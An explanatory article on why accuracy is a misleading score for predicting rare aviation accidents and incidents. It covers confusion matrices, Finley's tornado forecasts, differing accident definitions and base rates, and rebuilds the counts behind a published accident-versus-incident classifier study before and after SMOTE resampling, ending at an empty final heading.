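# Why accuracy misleads when predicting rare aviation accidents, and how to read a confusion matrix instead

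## Accident forecasts and the four counts that score them

Aviation accident prediction uses past records, such as flight data, incident reports and radar tracks, to estimate where an accident is more likely than usual. A model takes one case at a time (a flight, an approach, a month of traffic at one airport) and returns either a score or a yes or no. Airlines and regulators have far more flights, crews, aircraft and airports than they can examine closely, and a model helps them choose which to examine.

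That decision is part of a safety management system, an organisation's standing procedure for finding hazards, judging their seriousness and checking that its remedies work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying. Its safety management manual lists predictive analysis among the common types of safety analysis, and describes the main purpose of analysis as getting data to people with the power to act on it. A standard in ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), applicable from 26 November 2026, requires states to have procedures that direct their surveillance, which includes inspections and audits, towards areas of greater safety concern. Before the amendment, this was only a recommendation. Neither the manual nor the amendment requires anyone to predict a particular crash.

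The collision of an Army helicopter and a regional jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people on 29 January 2025, is a recent example of what happens without such sorting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had raw data showing more than 15,000 close calls there since October 2021 but did not analyse them until after the crash, KION reported from the accident investigators' findings. AIN's *In Wake of Crash, FAA Looking at Mixed Traffic at Multiple Airports* (2025) reports that the agency then used machine learning to mine tens of millions of data points, starting with ten "hot spots".

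The first airport was Las Vegas, where controllers were not issuing traffic advisories between returning air-tour helicopters and the airplanes arriving or departing. FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025) attributes a 30 percent fall in "proximity events" within three weeks to closer control of the helicopters and more advisories. That is a short period, and the readout gives no figures for airports where the FAA changed nothing. The drop is therefore weak evidence for the remedy and even weaker evidence for the analysis that picked the airport.

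NASA's *Mitigating Risk in Commercial Aviation Operations* describes software that helps dispatchers guide approaches and departures by predicting risks from the data of more than 200 airports. A newer FAA project uses Palantir's Foundry software to look for recurring patterns in runway incursions. The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026) reports that this project could not have prevented the fatal collision of an airliner and a fire truck at LaGuardia in March 2026, because it was not designed to predict a single event with several contributing causes.

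All of these tools depend on the claim that the cases they flag are more dangerous than the cases they don't flag. We can check that claim just by counting.

### The four counts

Take a set of cases with known outcomes and set the model's answer beside each one. If the model returns a score, first fix a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Every case then falls into exactly one of four boxes, and the table that holds the totals is the confusion matrix. (Statisticians and weather forecasters usually call it a contingency table.)

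| | Event occurred | No event occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Model raised an alarm** | Hit (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Model raised no alarm** | Miss (false negative) | Correct negative (true negative, correct rejection) |

The common performance measures are fractions built from these counts. They differ mainly in the denominator, which is the number of cases in the group being measured.

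| Measure | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (hits + misses) ÷ all cases | prevalence |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) ÷ all cases | fraction correct |
| Recall | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | sensitivity, hit rate, probability of detection |
| Precision | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | positive predictive value |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct negatives) | false positive rate |
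| False-alarm share | false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) | false alarm ratio, one minus precision |

Recall is the fraction of events that the model caught, and precision is the fraction of its alarms that were correct. Neither formula includes the correct negatives, but accuracy and the false-alarm rate both do. When the event is rare, that count is far larger than the other three. It pulls accuracy towards 100 percent and, for any model that raises few alarms, the false-alarm rate towards zero, almost regardless of how many of the events the model catches.

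### Accuracy at the airline accident rate

IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one per 759,646 flights. (The count depends on IATA's own definition of an accident, and other bodies draw the line elsewhere.) Now consider a "model" that predicts no accident for every flight. It has no hits, no false alarms, 51 misses and roughly 38.7 million correct negatives:

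accuracy = 1 − 51 ÷ 38,700,000 = 99.99987%

recall = 0 ÷ 51 = 0%

Its precision is undefined, because it never predicts an accident. This trivial model is called the majority rule because it always predicts the more common outcome, and its accuracy is the baseline that any other model's accuracy has to beat.

The majority rule's accuracy is hard to beat, even with a very useful model. Suppose a model predicted all 51 accidents and raised 52 false alarms in the same year. Airlines could prevent every accident by holding back 103 of 38.7 million flights. The model would still be less accurate than the majority rule, because it would make 52 errors instead of 51.

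A model and the majority rule make the same prediction whenever the model raises no alarm, so they differ only on the alarms. Each hit gives the model one more correct prediction than the majority rule, and each false alarm gives it one fewer. When the event is the rarer outcome, a model is therefore more accurate than the majority rule only if its hits outnumber its false alarms, meaning its precision exceeds 50 percent. At IATA's 2025 rate, the flagged flights would have to be about 380,000 times as dangerous as the average flight. A safety department might be delighted with a list of flights a hundred times as dangerous as average, but the model that produced it would still be less accurate than the majority rule.

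The majority rule's accuracy also changes with the accident rate, even when the model stays the same. In 2025, African carriers had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian carriers had 0.16, so the rule scores 99.99921 percent on the first group and 99.99998 percent on the second. Accuracy figures from two fleets, or from two test sets with different shares of accidents, are therefore little help in judging which model is better.

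### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists had this argument in 1884. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had begun issuing experimental tornado forecasts that March for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Working from surface weather maps, usually twice a day, he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. In July he published his results for March to May, with monthly "percentages of verification" of around 95 percent and above. Finley printed no confusion matrix. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the published figures into one:

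| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Accuracy is (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months after the paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in it. Finley had treated forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare. Anyone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent of the time.

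The other measures clearly distinguish the two forecasters. Finley's recall was 28 ÷ 51, or 55 percent, while the constant forecast's was zero. His precision was 28 percent, since a tornado followed 28 of his 100 alarms. A tornado followed only 23 of his 2,703 all-clears, so tornadoes were about 33 times as likely in a district with an alarm as in one without.

Murphy also reprints Finley's results by month and length of forecast, and working the measures out for each row shows how little accuracy registers:

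| Forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Majority rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 6 | 37 | 7 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 46% | 14% |
| April, 8-hour | 11 | 14 | 3 | 98.2% | 98.5% | 79% | 44% |
| May, 8-hour | 8 | 2 | 6 | 98.6% | 97.5% | 57% | 80% |
| May, 16-hour | 3 | 19 | 7 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 30% | 14% |

Precision ranges from 14 to 80 percent, while accuracy varies by only about four points. The counts are small, and the 80 percent comes from ten alarms. Finley beat the majority rule only with the 8-hour forecasts in May, the one row where his hits outnumbered his false alarms.

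Much of the 96.6 percent also required no skill. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random over the same 2,803 occasions would produce about two hits and still be almost 95 percent accurate. Stephenson also describes how Finley could have raised his accuracy to 97.4 percent by tossing a coin before each tornado forecast and issuing it only on heads. That would have left him with about 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses, halving his recall. Rewarding modellers for accuracy on rare events therefore gives them an incentive to discard warnings.

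Finley's forecasts were very probably more useful than the constant forecast to anyone able to act on a warning. The constant forecast leaves people unprepared for all 51 tornadoes, while Finley's would have let them prepare for 28, with 72 needless alerts. But that depends on the burden of each alert and the harm a warning prevents, and Stephenson adds that real skill does not guarantee value to any user. In 1887 General William B. Hazen of the Signal Corps ordered an end to tornado forecasting because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the US National Weather Service's history *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. The next official attempt came in March 1948, five days after a tornado had destroyed 117 aircraft at an Air Force base near Oklahoma City. Hazen may have been wrong, but he was right to compare the harm from forecasts with the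 harm from tornadoes, and Finley's 96.6 percent accuracy could not have helped him do that.

### Gilbert's and Peirce's replacements

Gilbert did more than object. He proposed a score that leaves out the correct negatives and takes away the hits that luck would supply. With 100 alarms and 51 tornadoes among 2,803 occasions, chance alone should produce 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted that number from the hits, and also from the count of occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

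(28 − 1.8) ÷ (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.216

In November 1884 the philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a different score. It treats the forecasts as if an infallible forecaster made some fraction *i* of them and a random guesser made the rest. The infallible forecaster predicts every tornado and never raises a false alarm. The guesser predicts a tornado equally often whether or not one is coming, and so adds the same amount to recall and to the false-alarm rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall therefore cancels the guesser's contribution and leaves *i*. For Finley that gives 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523, as if an infallible forecaster had made just over half of his forecasts. Peirce's score is still used under several names, including informedness.

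Unlike accuracy, both scores give the majority rule exactly zero. They still differ widely on Finley's forecasts because they treat the 72 false alarms differently. Gilbert compared them with the 28 hits and 23 misses, so they lower his score substantially. They have little effect on Peirce's score because he divided them by the 2,752 tornado-free occasions.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who had proposed a score of his own, doubted that any correction could fix a percentage that mixed two such different kinds of forecast. He wrote in 1888 that removing the element of chance from such percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". It is still sound advice for a reader who has the four counts to examine the alarms separately from the cases with no alarm before accepting any single number.

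### Two measures with nearly the same name

Finley's 72 false alarms yield two quite different percentages. Dividing them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado gives a false-alarm rate of 2.6 percent, which is how often he raised an alarm when no tornado occurred. Dividing them by his 100 alarms gives a false-alarm share of 72 percent, which is how often an alarm was false. A controller or dispatcher who receives alarms all day experiences the false-alarm share. A vendor will find the false-alarm rate more attractive, because for rare events it can be tiny while nearly every alarm is false.

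The names are easy to confuse. Weather forecasters call the first quantity the false alarm *rate* and the second the false alarm *ratio*, and abbreviate either to FAR. Some aviation studies call the second the "false alert rate". *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction notice in a meteorological journal, was published because its authors had printed "rate" where they meant "ratio". It also surveyed articles published by the American Meteorological Society between 2001 and 2007, and found that 10 of the 26 that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It suggested "probability of false detection" for the rate and "probability of false alarm" for the ratio, but radar engineers have long used "probability of false alarm" for the rate.

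A teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, correctly gives Finley's false alarm ratio as 72 percent, but then wrongly puts the odds that one of his tornado forecasts would be a hit rather than a false alarm at roughly 45 to 1. His table has 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so the odds were about 5 to 2 against a hit. The figure of 45 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a warning when a tornado came with the odds of a warning when none did. Anyone buying a model because of its low "false alarm rate" can avoid a similar mistake by asking for the denominator or, better, for all four counts.

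## Defining the event and finding its true frequency

Before filling in a confusion matrix, an analyst has to decide which occurrences count as events and what counts as a single case. These decisions set the base rate, and therefore the accuracy of the majority rule, before any model exists.

### What counts as an accident

Three tallies of airliner accidents in 2025 differ by a factor of two. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 51 accidents, 8 of them fatal. ICAO counts 85, 4 of them fatal. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which draws on the foundation's Aviation Safety Network database, has 101, of which 12 were fatal. IATA and ICAO counted nearly the same amount of traffic (38.7 million and 38 million flights), so most of the gap between them must come from their criteria:

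| | IATA | ICAO | Flight Safety Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidents (fatal)** | 51 (8) | 85 (4) | 101 (12) |
| **Aircraft** | 5,700 kg or more, no piston engines | over 5,700 kg | models certified for more than 14 passengers |
| **Flights** | scheduled, charter and repositioning | scheduled only | scheduled and non-scheduled |
| **Serious injury, nobody killed** | not enough | enough | enough |
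| **Damage** | repair above $1 million or 10% of hull value, or a hull loss | serious structural damage, whatever the cost | as ICAO |

Injuries make the biggest difference. ICAO applies the definition in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, under which one serious injury makes an accident even if the aircraft is undamaged. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch sets out very similar wording in *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004). A serious injury includes any fracture except a simple one of the fingers, toes or nose. A passenger who breaks an ankle in turbulence has therefore been in an accident, and one who breaks a toe probably hasn't. IATA would count neither. (Its text asks for all of its criteria at once, but only 8 of its 51 accidents killed anyone, so either a death or costly damage is evidently enough.)

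ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025) lists 25 accidents to scheduled flights in the European region, so the two definitions can be compared case by case. Six were turbulence encounters, six happened during ground handling and two were evacuations, and none of these 14 is on IATA's list. Only six of the other 11 match an accident on IATA's list by date and aircraft type. The region also had five accidents on non-scheduled flights. ICAO leaves these out of its headline count, but IATA's 51 include two of them, both to cargo aircraft. For the same set of flights, the gap between the two definitions is therefore wider than the gap between 85 and 51.

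A death counts under both definitions, so differences over injuries and repair bills can't explain why IATA counts twice as many fatal accidents as ICAO. The most likely reason is non-scheduled flights.

The base rate depends on the choice of event, even within one organisation's figures. ICAO's 2025 rate was 2.2 per million departures for all accidents and 0.11 per million for fatal accidents. Switching the target from all accidents to fatal ones therefore cuts the base rate about twentyfold on the same flights. The rarer target also has a less stable rate. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024) lists one fatal accident in 2023, and ICAO's later figures list ten in 2024 and four in 2025, giving rates of 0.03, 0.27 and 0.11 per million. Pooling the three years gives about 0.14 per million, which is a safer figure to plan with than any single year's rate.

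Labels can also reflect things that have little to do with danger. IATA's damage criterion is the lower of $1 million and 10 percent of the hull value. An aircraft worth $3 million crosses it with a $300,000 repair, while one worth $100 million needs a repair above $1 million. A model trained on these labels could rate cheap, old aircraft as riskier partly because a smaller repair bill qualifies. Similarly, IATA stopped publishing hull-loss rates by engine type in 2025 because owners sometimes left an aircraft unrepaired for economic reasons rather than because the damage was severe. It also revised its definition of an accident in 2023 and again in 2025, so a training set built from successive annual editions would mix definitions.

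An accident category can also include events that its name doesn't suggest. Flight Safety Foundation counts four accidents in 2025 as related to mid-air collisions, but only two involved a collision, one of them with a weather balloon. In the other two, cabin crew suffered serious injuries when pilots manoeuvred in response to collision-avoidance alerts.

### The unit and the time horizon

Published accident rates are usually per flight, but a model can score an approach, an airport-month or an airline-year instead. Take an airline with 500,000 flights a year, each carrying IATA's average risk of 1.32 accidents per million flights. The chance of at least one accident in *n* flights is 1 − e^(−0.00000132 × *n*):

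| One case is | Flights in it | Chance of an accident | Majority rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a flight | 1 | 0.00013% | 99.99987% |
| a day | 1,370 | 0.18% | 99.82% |
| a month | 41,667 | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| a year | 500,000 | 48% | 52% |

The event is no longer rare by the bottom row because each case now contains half a million flights. Grouping flights this way doesn't make anyone better at foreseeing accidents, and it makes each alarm less specific. A warning that an accident is likely this year might justify a larger training budget, but it gives a dispatcher no reason to hold back any particular flight.

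The time horizon also determines which alarms count as hits. Suppose a model flags an airport for March but not for April, and an accident happens there on 2 April. With a one-month horizon, this counts as a false alarm and a miss, but with a three-month horizon it counts as a hit. Developers should fix the horizon before they see any results and base it on how long the user needs to act, which can range from seconds for a crew abandoning a landing to weeks for someone arranging an inspection.

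A narrow unit limits which accidents a model can catch. Of Flight Safety Foundation's 101 accidents, 38 happened during approach or landing, so a perfect model of approaches would have a recall of 38 percent if the buyer was concerned with all accidents. Six of ICAO's 25 European accidents happened to stationary aircraft, and a model using in-flight data would have little chance of predicting those.

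The accident count and the traffic count also have to cover the same flights. IATA assigns an accident to the operator's home region, which suits a model that ranks airlines. ICAO assigns it to the state where it happened, which suits a model that ranks airports. US runway statistics use operations as the denominator. An operation is one takeoff or one landing, so a flight normally counts as two.

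### Three questions that share a name

Papers on "accident prediction" answer at least three different questions, and their scores are not comparable.

An airline usually wants to know whether a given flight will have an accident. The cases are then all flights, and the base rate is one or two accidents per million.

Other models estimate how severe an accident is once one has happened. Their data include only accidents, so a fatal outcome is no longer very rare. Of the 85 accidents ICAO counted in 2025, 4 were fatal, as were 8 of IATA's 51 and 13 of the 34 corporate-jet accidents in Flight Safety Foundation's count. Such a model might help someone plan rescue services or design a safer cabin, but it can't predict which flight will have an accident.

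A third group sorts reports into accidents and incidents, as Sharma and colleagues do. This can save work for an office with a backlog of unlabelled reports, but it is a strange basis for a warning system because, by IATA's definition, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". If a model separates the two almost perfectly, its inputs probably include information about the result.

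Severity models and report sorters are popular partly because the data are easy to get. Accident and incident databases are often public, but they include only flights on which something went wrong. The Aviation Safety Network's database, for example, lists accidents and events such as severe runway incursions, near collisions and takeoffs from taxiways. Its "negative" cases are therefore near-accidents rather than ordinary flights.

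Turboprops had a higher accident rate than jets, but IATA's accident list alone doesn't show this. Its 51 accidents involved 36 jets and 15 turboprops, but jets made far more flights. IATA's rates of 1.03 accidents per million flights for jets and 4.08 for turboprops imply about 35 million jet flights and 3.7 million turboprop flights. The same problem affects every other input, such as weather, time of day or crew experience. We need to know how often each appears among flights that landed safely as well as among accidents. A developer can sample the safe flights instead of using them all, but must record what fraction they kept.

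### Inputs from after the event

Investigators also fill in many database fields after the event, including aircraft damage. Serious structural damage is part of the definition of an accident, so a model that receives "aircraft damage: substantial" can sort reports very well, but that information doesn't exist before takeoff. Injuries, evacuations and repair costs cause the same problem.

Missing investigation reports can cause a leak that is harder to spot. By January 2026, only 3 of the 51 accidents IATA recorded for 2025 had a final report. Flight Safety Foundation puts the share at about 58 percent for airline accidents from 2020 to 2024. The cause field is therefore often blank, and the blanks are not random. IATA uses the label "other end state" partly for accidents with too little information to classify, and notes that the African region accounts for most of these since 2018. A model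 trained on that label may learn where investigations stall.

The simple but tedious remedy is to check whether each input's value would have been in the system when the alarm was due, and to delete the input if not.

### Runway incursions as a substitute target

According to ICAO, commercial air transport had no runway-incursion accidents worldwide in 2025. A model built to predict them would have had no hits and no misses that year, so its recall would have been undefined. The danger remained, as the LaGuardia collision showed the following March. When accidents are this rare, developers often predict a precursor instead, which is a more common event that can lead to the accident.

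The FAA records a runway incursion whenever an aircraft, a vehicle or a person is wrongly inside a runway's protected area. Ryan's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports 1,758 US incursions for fiscal 2024. Nine of them were in the two most serious categories, A (a collision was narrowly avoided) and B (there was a significant potential for collision). In 2025 the total fell by about 1 percent, to a figure the FAA gives only as "over 1,600". Serious incursions rose by 44 percent, but that is an increase from nine to about 13, which could easily be chance.

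The precursor provides hundreds of examples a year where the accident provided none, so a developer can at least train a model and count its errors. But the precursor is still rare. NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, reports 29.489 incursions per million operations for 2024, or one in about 34,000, so the majority rule is still 99.997 percent accurate. Serious incursions occurred at a rate of 0.124 per million, or one in about 8 million operations. That makes them rarer than IATA's accidents, so a developer who counts only the most serious precursors loses the benefit of switching from accidents to precursors. The comparison is rough, since the US figures also cover airports used mainly by private aircraft.

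The risk of an accident is the chance of a precursor, such as an incursion, multiplied by the chance that the precursor ends in an accident. A model of incursions estimates only the first factor, so using it to rank accident risk assumes that the chance of an incursion ending in an accident is much the same everywhere.

The US figures give some reason to doubt that. From 2023 to 2024, the rate of all incursions fell by 12 percent and the rate of serious ones by 69 percent, so the serious share dropped from 1.2 to 0.4 percent. The causes also seem to differ. Pilot deviations accounted for nearly 62 percent of incursions in fiscal 2024, yet AVweb's *Study Finds Runway Incursion Hotspots at U.S. Airports* reports that controller errors played a part in most of the serious ones. A model trained on all incursions may learn to find places where pilots take a wrong turn but miss the conditions in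 which controllers put two aircraft on one runway. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether success at predicting a precursor carries over to accidents.

### Ranking places instead of flights

Ranking places raises the base rate again, because many flights pass through each place. The FAA ranked places in its machine-learning search for hot spots, and it does the same in its 2026 project with Palantir's software.

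There is little reason to buy such a machine-learning model if it can't predict next year's incursions better than last year's counts do. The FAA's mitigation programme already finds problem locations by counting incursions. A location qualifies if it has three or more in one calendar year or averages at least one a year (FAA, *Runway Incursion Mitigation (RIM) Program Inventory of Airport Locations*, 2026). The programme's database covers about 520 airports with control towers, 19,207 mapped incursions and 7,526 places with nonstandard taxiway layouts (Healey, Debban and colleagues, *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report*, 2026). The FAA has put 248 locations on its priority list since the programme began, and airports have treated 112 of them.

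The choice of unit also matters. AIN (2026) reports that the FAA now lists specific intersections instead of general airport areas. In making that change, the FAA removed eight locations from the list and identified five new ones.

Identifying a hazardous location is useful because a new sign or a rebuilt taxiway there protects every later flight, and no one has to know which flight needed it. Healey and colleagues report 77 percent fewer incursions per year after treatment, averaged over 98 locations. The true effect is probably smaller, because locations get onto the list by having a bad record, and some bad records are due to chance. If incursions occur at random, a location that averages one a year has an 8 percent chance of three or more in any given year, and a better than even chance of at least one such year in ten. Its count would then usually fall even without treatment. The 98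 are also the locations that the programme credits with shrinking its list, so sites where the treatment failed may be missing from the average. It would be fairer to compare the treated locations with untreated ones that had equally bad records.

The ranking differs from accident risk in two further ways. The rule uses counts rather than rates, so a busy intersection can qualify even if its risk per aircraft is ordinary. The database also covers only deviations by pilots, vehicles and pedestrians, so it leaves out incursions that the FAA attributes to controllers alone. That omission is considerable because controller errors are often involved in the serious cases.

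### Base rates by event and unit

The table lists each target's base rate and the majority rule's accuracy. The airline rows use the same 500,000 flights a year as before. The airport-month row assumes that fiscal 2024's incursions were spread evenly and at random over 520 airports. Real incursions cluster, so the true share of months with an incursion is lower. The location row assumes that all 136 places still awaiting treatment are among the 7,526 with nonstandard layouts.

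| Event | One case is | Base rate | Majority rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident, ICAO 2025 | a scheduled departure | 1 in 9.5 million | 99.99999% |
| Serious runway incursion, US 2024 | a takeoff or landing | 1 in 8.1 million | 99.99999% |
| Fatal accident, IATA 2025 | a flight | 1 in 4.8 million | 99.99998% |
| Accident, IATA 2025 | a flight | 1 in 760,000 | 99.99987% |
| Accident, ICAO 2025 | a scheduled departure | 1 in 450,000 | 99.99978% |
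| Accident, IATA 2025 | a turboprop flight | 1 in 245,000 | 99.9996% |
| Any runway incursion, US 2024 | a takeoff or landing | 1 in 34,000 | 99.997% |
| Serious category, US fiscal 2024 | a reported incursion | 1 in 195 | 99.5% |
| Active place on the FAA's priority list | a nonstandard taxiway location | 1 in 55 | 98.2% |
| Fatal outcome, ICAO 2025 | an accident | 1 in 21 | 95.3% |
| At least one accident, IATA rate | a month at one airline | 1 in 19 | 94.6% |
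| Fatal outcome, IATA 2025 | an accident | 1 in 6 | 84.3% |
| At least one runway incursion, US fiscal 2024 | a month at one airport | at most 1 in 4 | at least 75% |
| At least one accident, IATA rate | a year at one airline | 1 in 2 | 52% |

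## Reading a published confusion matrix step by step

Papers on accident prediction often print a confusion matrix, or enough rounded scores for a reader to rebuild one. Reading the matrix in a fixed order helps, because mixing up the classes or axes will make every later step wrong.

1. Find out which class the paper calls "positive".
2. Find out which axis holds the actual outcomes.
3. Add up the cases in each actual class.
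4. Divide the larger class by the total to get the majority rule's accuracy, and compare the model's accuracy with it.
5. Read the recall for each class.
6. Read the precision for each class.
7. Decide which of the two errors is more dangerous.

Steps 1 to 6 need only arithmetic, but step 7 depends on how the predictions will be used. Following general advice about rare events at that step can lead to the opposite of the right answer.

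### Positive classes and table axes

The positive class is the one whose detection the paper is scoring. It need not be the rarer class or the worse outcome, but the choice can change a score a great deal. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial that uses invented test results, gives a table with 40 hits, 10 misses, 20 false alarms and 930 correct negatives. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.727. With the same predictions, treating the other class as positive raises the F1 score to 0.984 and leaves accuracy at 0.970.

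Analysts who don't choose a positive class may get one by default. According to the documentation page caret's *confusionMatrix*, the R package caret treats the first of two labels as positive unless the analyst names the other. R normally sorts labels alphabetically, so "accident" would be the positive class and "incident" the negative. The Python library scikit-learn also sorts the labels, but its *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix* puts the true negatives in the first label's cell, which makes "accident" the negative class. An analyst following caret's convention and one following scikit-learn's could therefore publish "recall" for opposite classes.

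The two packages also lay out the table differently. Caret puts predictions in the rows, while scikit-learn puts actual outcomes there. A reader who mistakes one layout for the other will swap recall and precision but still get the same accuracy. The class totals can be used to check the layout. If a test set contains 281 real incidents, the row or column that adds up to 281 holds the actual incidents.

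### The class totals in Sharma's study

In *Data-Driven Decision-Making in Aviation Safety Management Systems*, Sharma, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model to tell accidents from incidents in the records of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates the two classes. XGBoost adds decision trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

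The data cover January 2015 to July 2025 and contain 17,275 events, of which 15,870 are accidents and 1,405 are incidents. The majority rule therefore calls every event an accident, and its accuracy is

15,870 ÷ 17,275 = 91.9%

The paper gives the incidents' share as 9.14 percent, but 1,405 is 8.13 percent of the total. Its two shares, 91.86 and 9.14 percent, also add up to 101 percent instead of 100.

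Accidents outnumber incidents 11 to 1 in the data only because of how the NTSB keeps its records. The database contains civil aviation accidents and "selected incidents", according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Search*. In everyday flying, incidents are far more common than accidents, as Sharma and colleagues note.

The paper scores both classes, so a reader can treat either as positive. The counts below treat incidents as positive because most of the paper's discussion concerns finding them. The paper uses its terms inconsistently, calling accidents labelled as incidents "false negatives" for the random forest and "false positives" for the other two models.

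All three models had an accuracy of 0.93 when first trained, but they found fewer than a third of the incidents. Sharma and colleagues then retrained them with SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes how the method takes a real example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them. This can distort the probabilities a model gives, although Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found the effect small in tree-based models. Sharma and colleagues correctly set the test data aside before applying SMOTE to the training data, which kept artificial incidents out of the test set and preserved its original mix of classes.

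The paper reports these scores for the random forest:

| Random forest | Accuracy | Incident recall | Incident precision | Accident recall | Accident precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before SMOTE** | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| **After SMOTE** | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

### Rebuilding the counts

Scores rounded to two decimals don't show how many events they are based on, so it helps to convert them back into counts. That requires the size of the test set, which the paper's text doesn't state. But the paper reports that the SVM correctly identified 245 incidents after SMOTE, with a recall of 0.87, so the test set must have held about 281 to 283 incidents. Since 20 percent of the 1,405 incidents is 281, the researchers almost certainly held back a fifth of the data for testing, or about 281 incidents and 3,174 accidents.

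For the random forest before SMOTE, recall gives the hits and precision then gives the false alarms:

hits ≈ 0.27 × 281 ≈ 76

alarms ≈ 76 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 112, so about 36 are false

We can refine this by trying nearby whole numbers. With 76 hits, the F1 score would round to 0.39, but the published score is 0.38. The only counts that reproduce every score in the paper's table are 75 hits with 35 or 36 false alarms.

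After SMOTE, the same method gives 0.84 × 281 ≈ 236 hits. Accident recall is 0.90, so the forest labelled about a tenth of the 3,174 accidents, or about 317, as incidents. The scores are rounded, so the actual count could be anywhere from 306 to 318, but the argument holds across that range.

| Random forest | Incidents labelled incident (hits) | Incidents labelled accident (misses) | Accidents labelled incident (false alarms) | Accidents labelled accident (correct negatives) |
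|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before SMOTE** | 75 | 206 | 36 | 3,138 |
| **After SMOTE** | 236 | 45 | 317 | 2,857 |

Baygin and colleagues describe a systematic version of this check, which tries every possible pair of hits and correct negatives and keeps those that reproduce all the printed scores after rounding. In their example, with 100 events and 900 non-events, nine pairs fit scores printed to two decimals, but only one fits the same scores printed to four. If no pair fits, the scores cannot all have come from the stated test set. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) develops tests of this kind, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes software that runs them. The reader also has to know how the study combined its results, because some studies average their scores over several rounds of testing. Baygin and colleagues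 show that such averages can fail a check designed for a single test set even when they are correct.

A paper that omits its class totals may still reveal the base rate. Accuracy is an average of the two classes' recalls, weighted by the size of each class, so

base rate = (accident recall − accuracy) ÷ (accident recall − incident recall)

For the forest before SMOTE, this gives (0.99 − 0.93) ÷ (0.99 − 0.27), or 8.3 percent, close to the true 8.1. Because the scores are rounded, the answer could be anywhere from 6.9 to 9.7 percent. The scores after SMOTE are almost useless for estimating the base rate, because the two recalls are so close that any rate from 0 to 17 percent would fit.

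### Accuracy, recall and precision before and after SMOTE

On the test set, the majority rule classifies 3,174 of 3,455 events correctly. Before SMOTE, the forest classifies 3,213 correctly, 39 more than the majority rule. After SMOTE, it classifies 3,093 correctly, 81 fewer than the majority rule.

| | Accuracy | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| **Random forest before SMOTE** | 93.0% | 75 of 281 |
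| **Majority rule** | 91.9% | 0 of 281 |
| **Random forest after SMOTE** | 89.5% | 236 of 281 |

By accuracy, the forest before SMOTE ranks first, although it misses nearly three quarters of the incidents. The majority rule, which finds none, ranks above the forest after SMOTE, which finds 84 percent. Caret reports the majority rule's accuracy as the "no information rate" and tests whether the model beats it. The forest before SMOTE would pass that test, since a lead of 39 would occur by chance only about once in a hundred tries. The forest after SMOTE would fail, much as Finley's tornado forecasts were less accurate than always predicting "no tornado".

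Scores for the common class need the same comparison. Because 92 percent of the records are accidents, the majority rule, which labels every record an accident, has an accident recall of 1.00 and an accident precision of 0.92. The forest before SMOTE has a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.94, so its accident scores barely differ from the majority rule's.

Incident precision is more informative. Of the events the forest labelled as incidents, 68 percent were incidents before SMOTE and 43 percent afterwards, compared with 8 percent of all records. SMOTE raised the number of records labelled as incidents from 111 to 553, which added 161 real incidents and 281 mislabelled accidents. These precisions would change in a database with a different share of incidents.

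### Which error is dangerous

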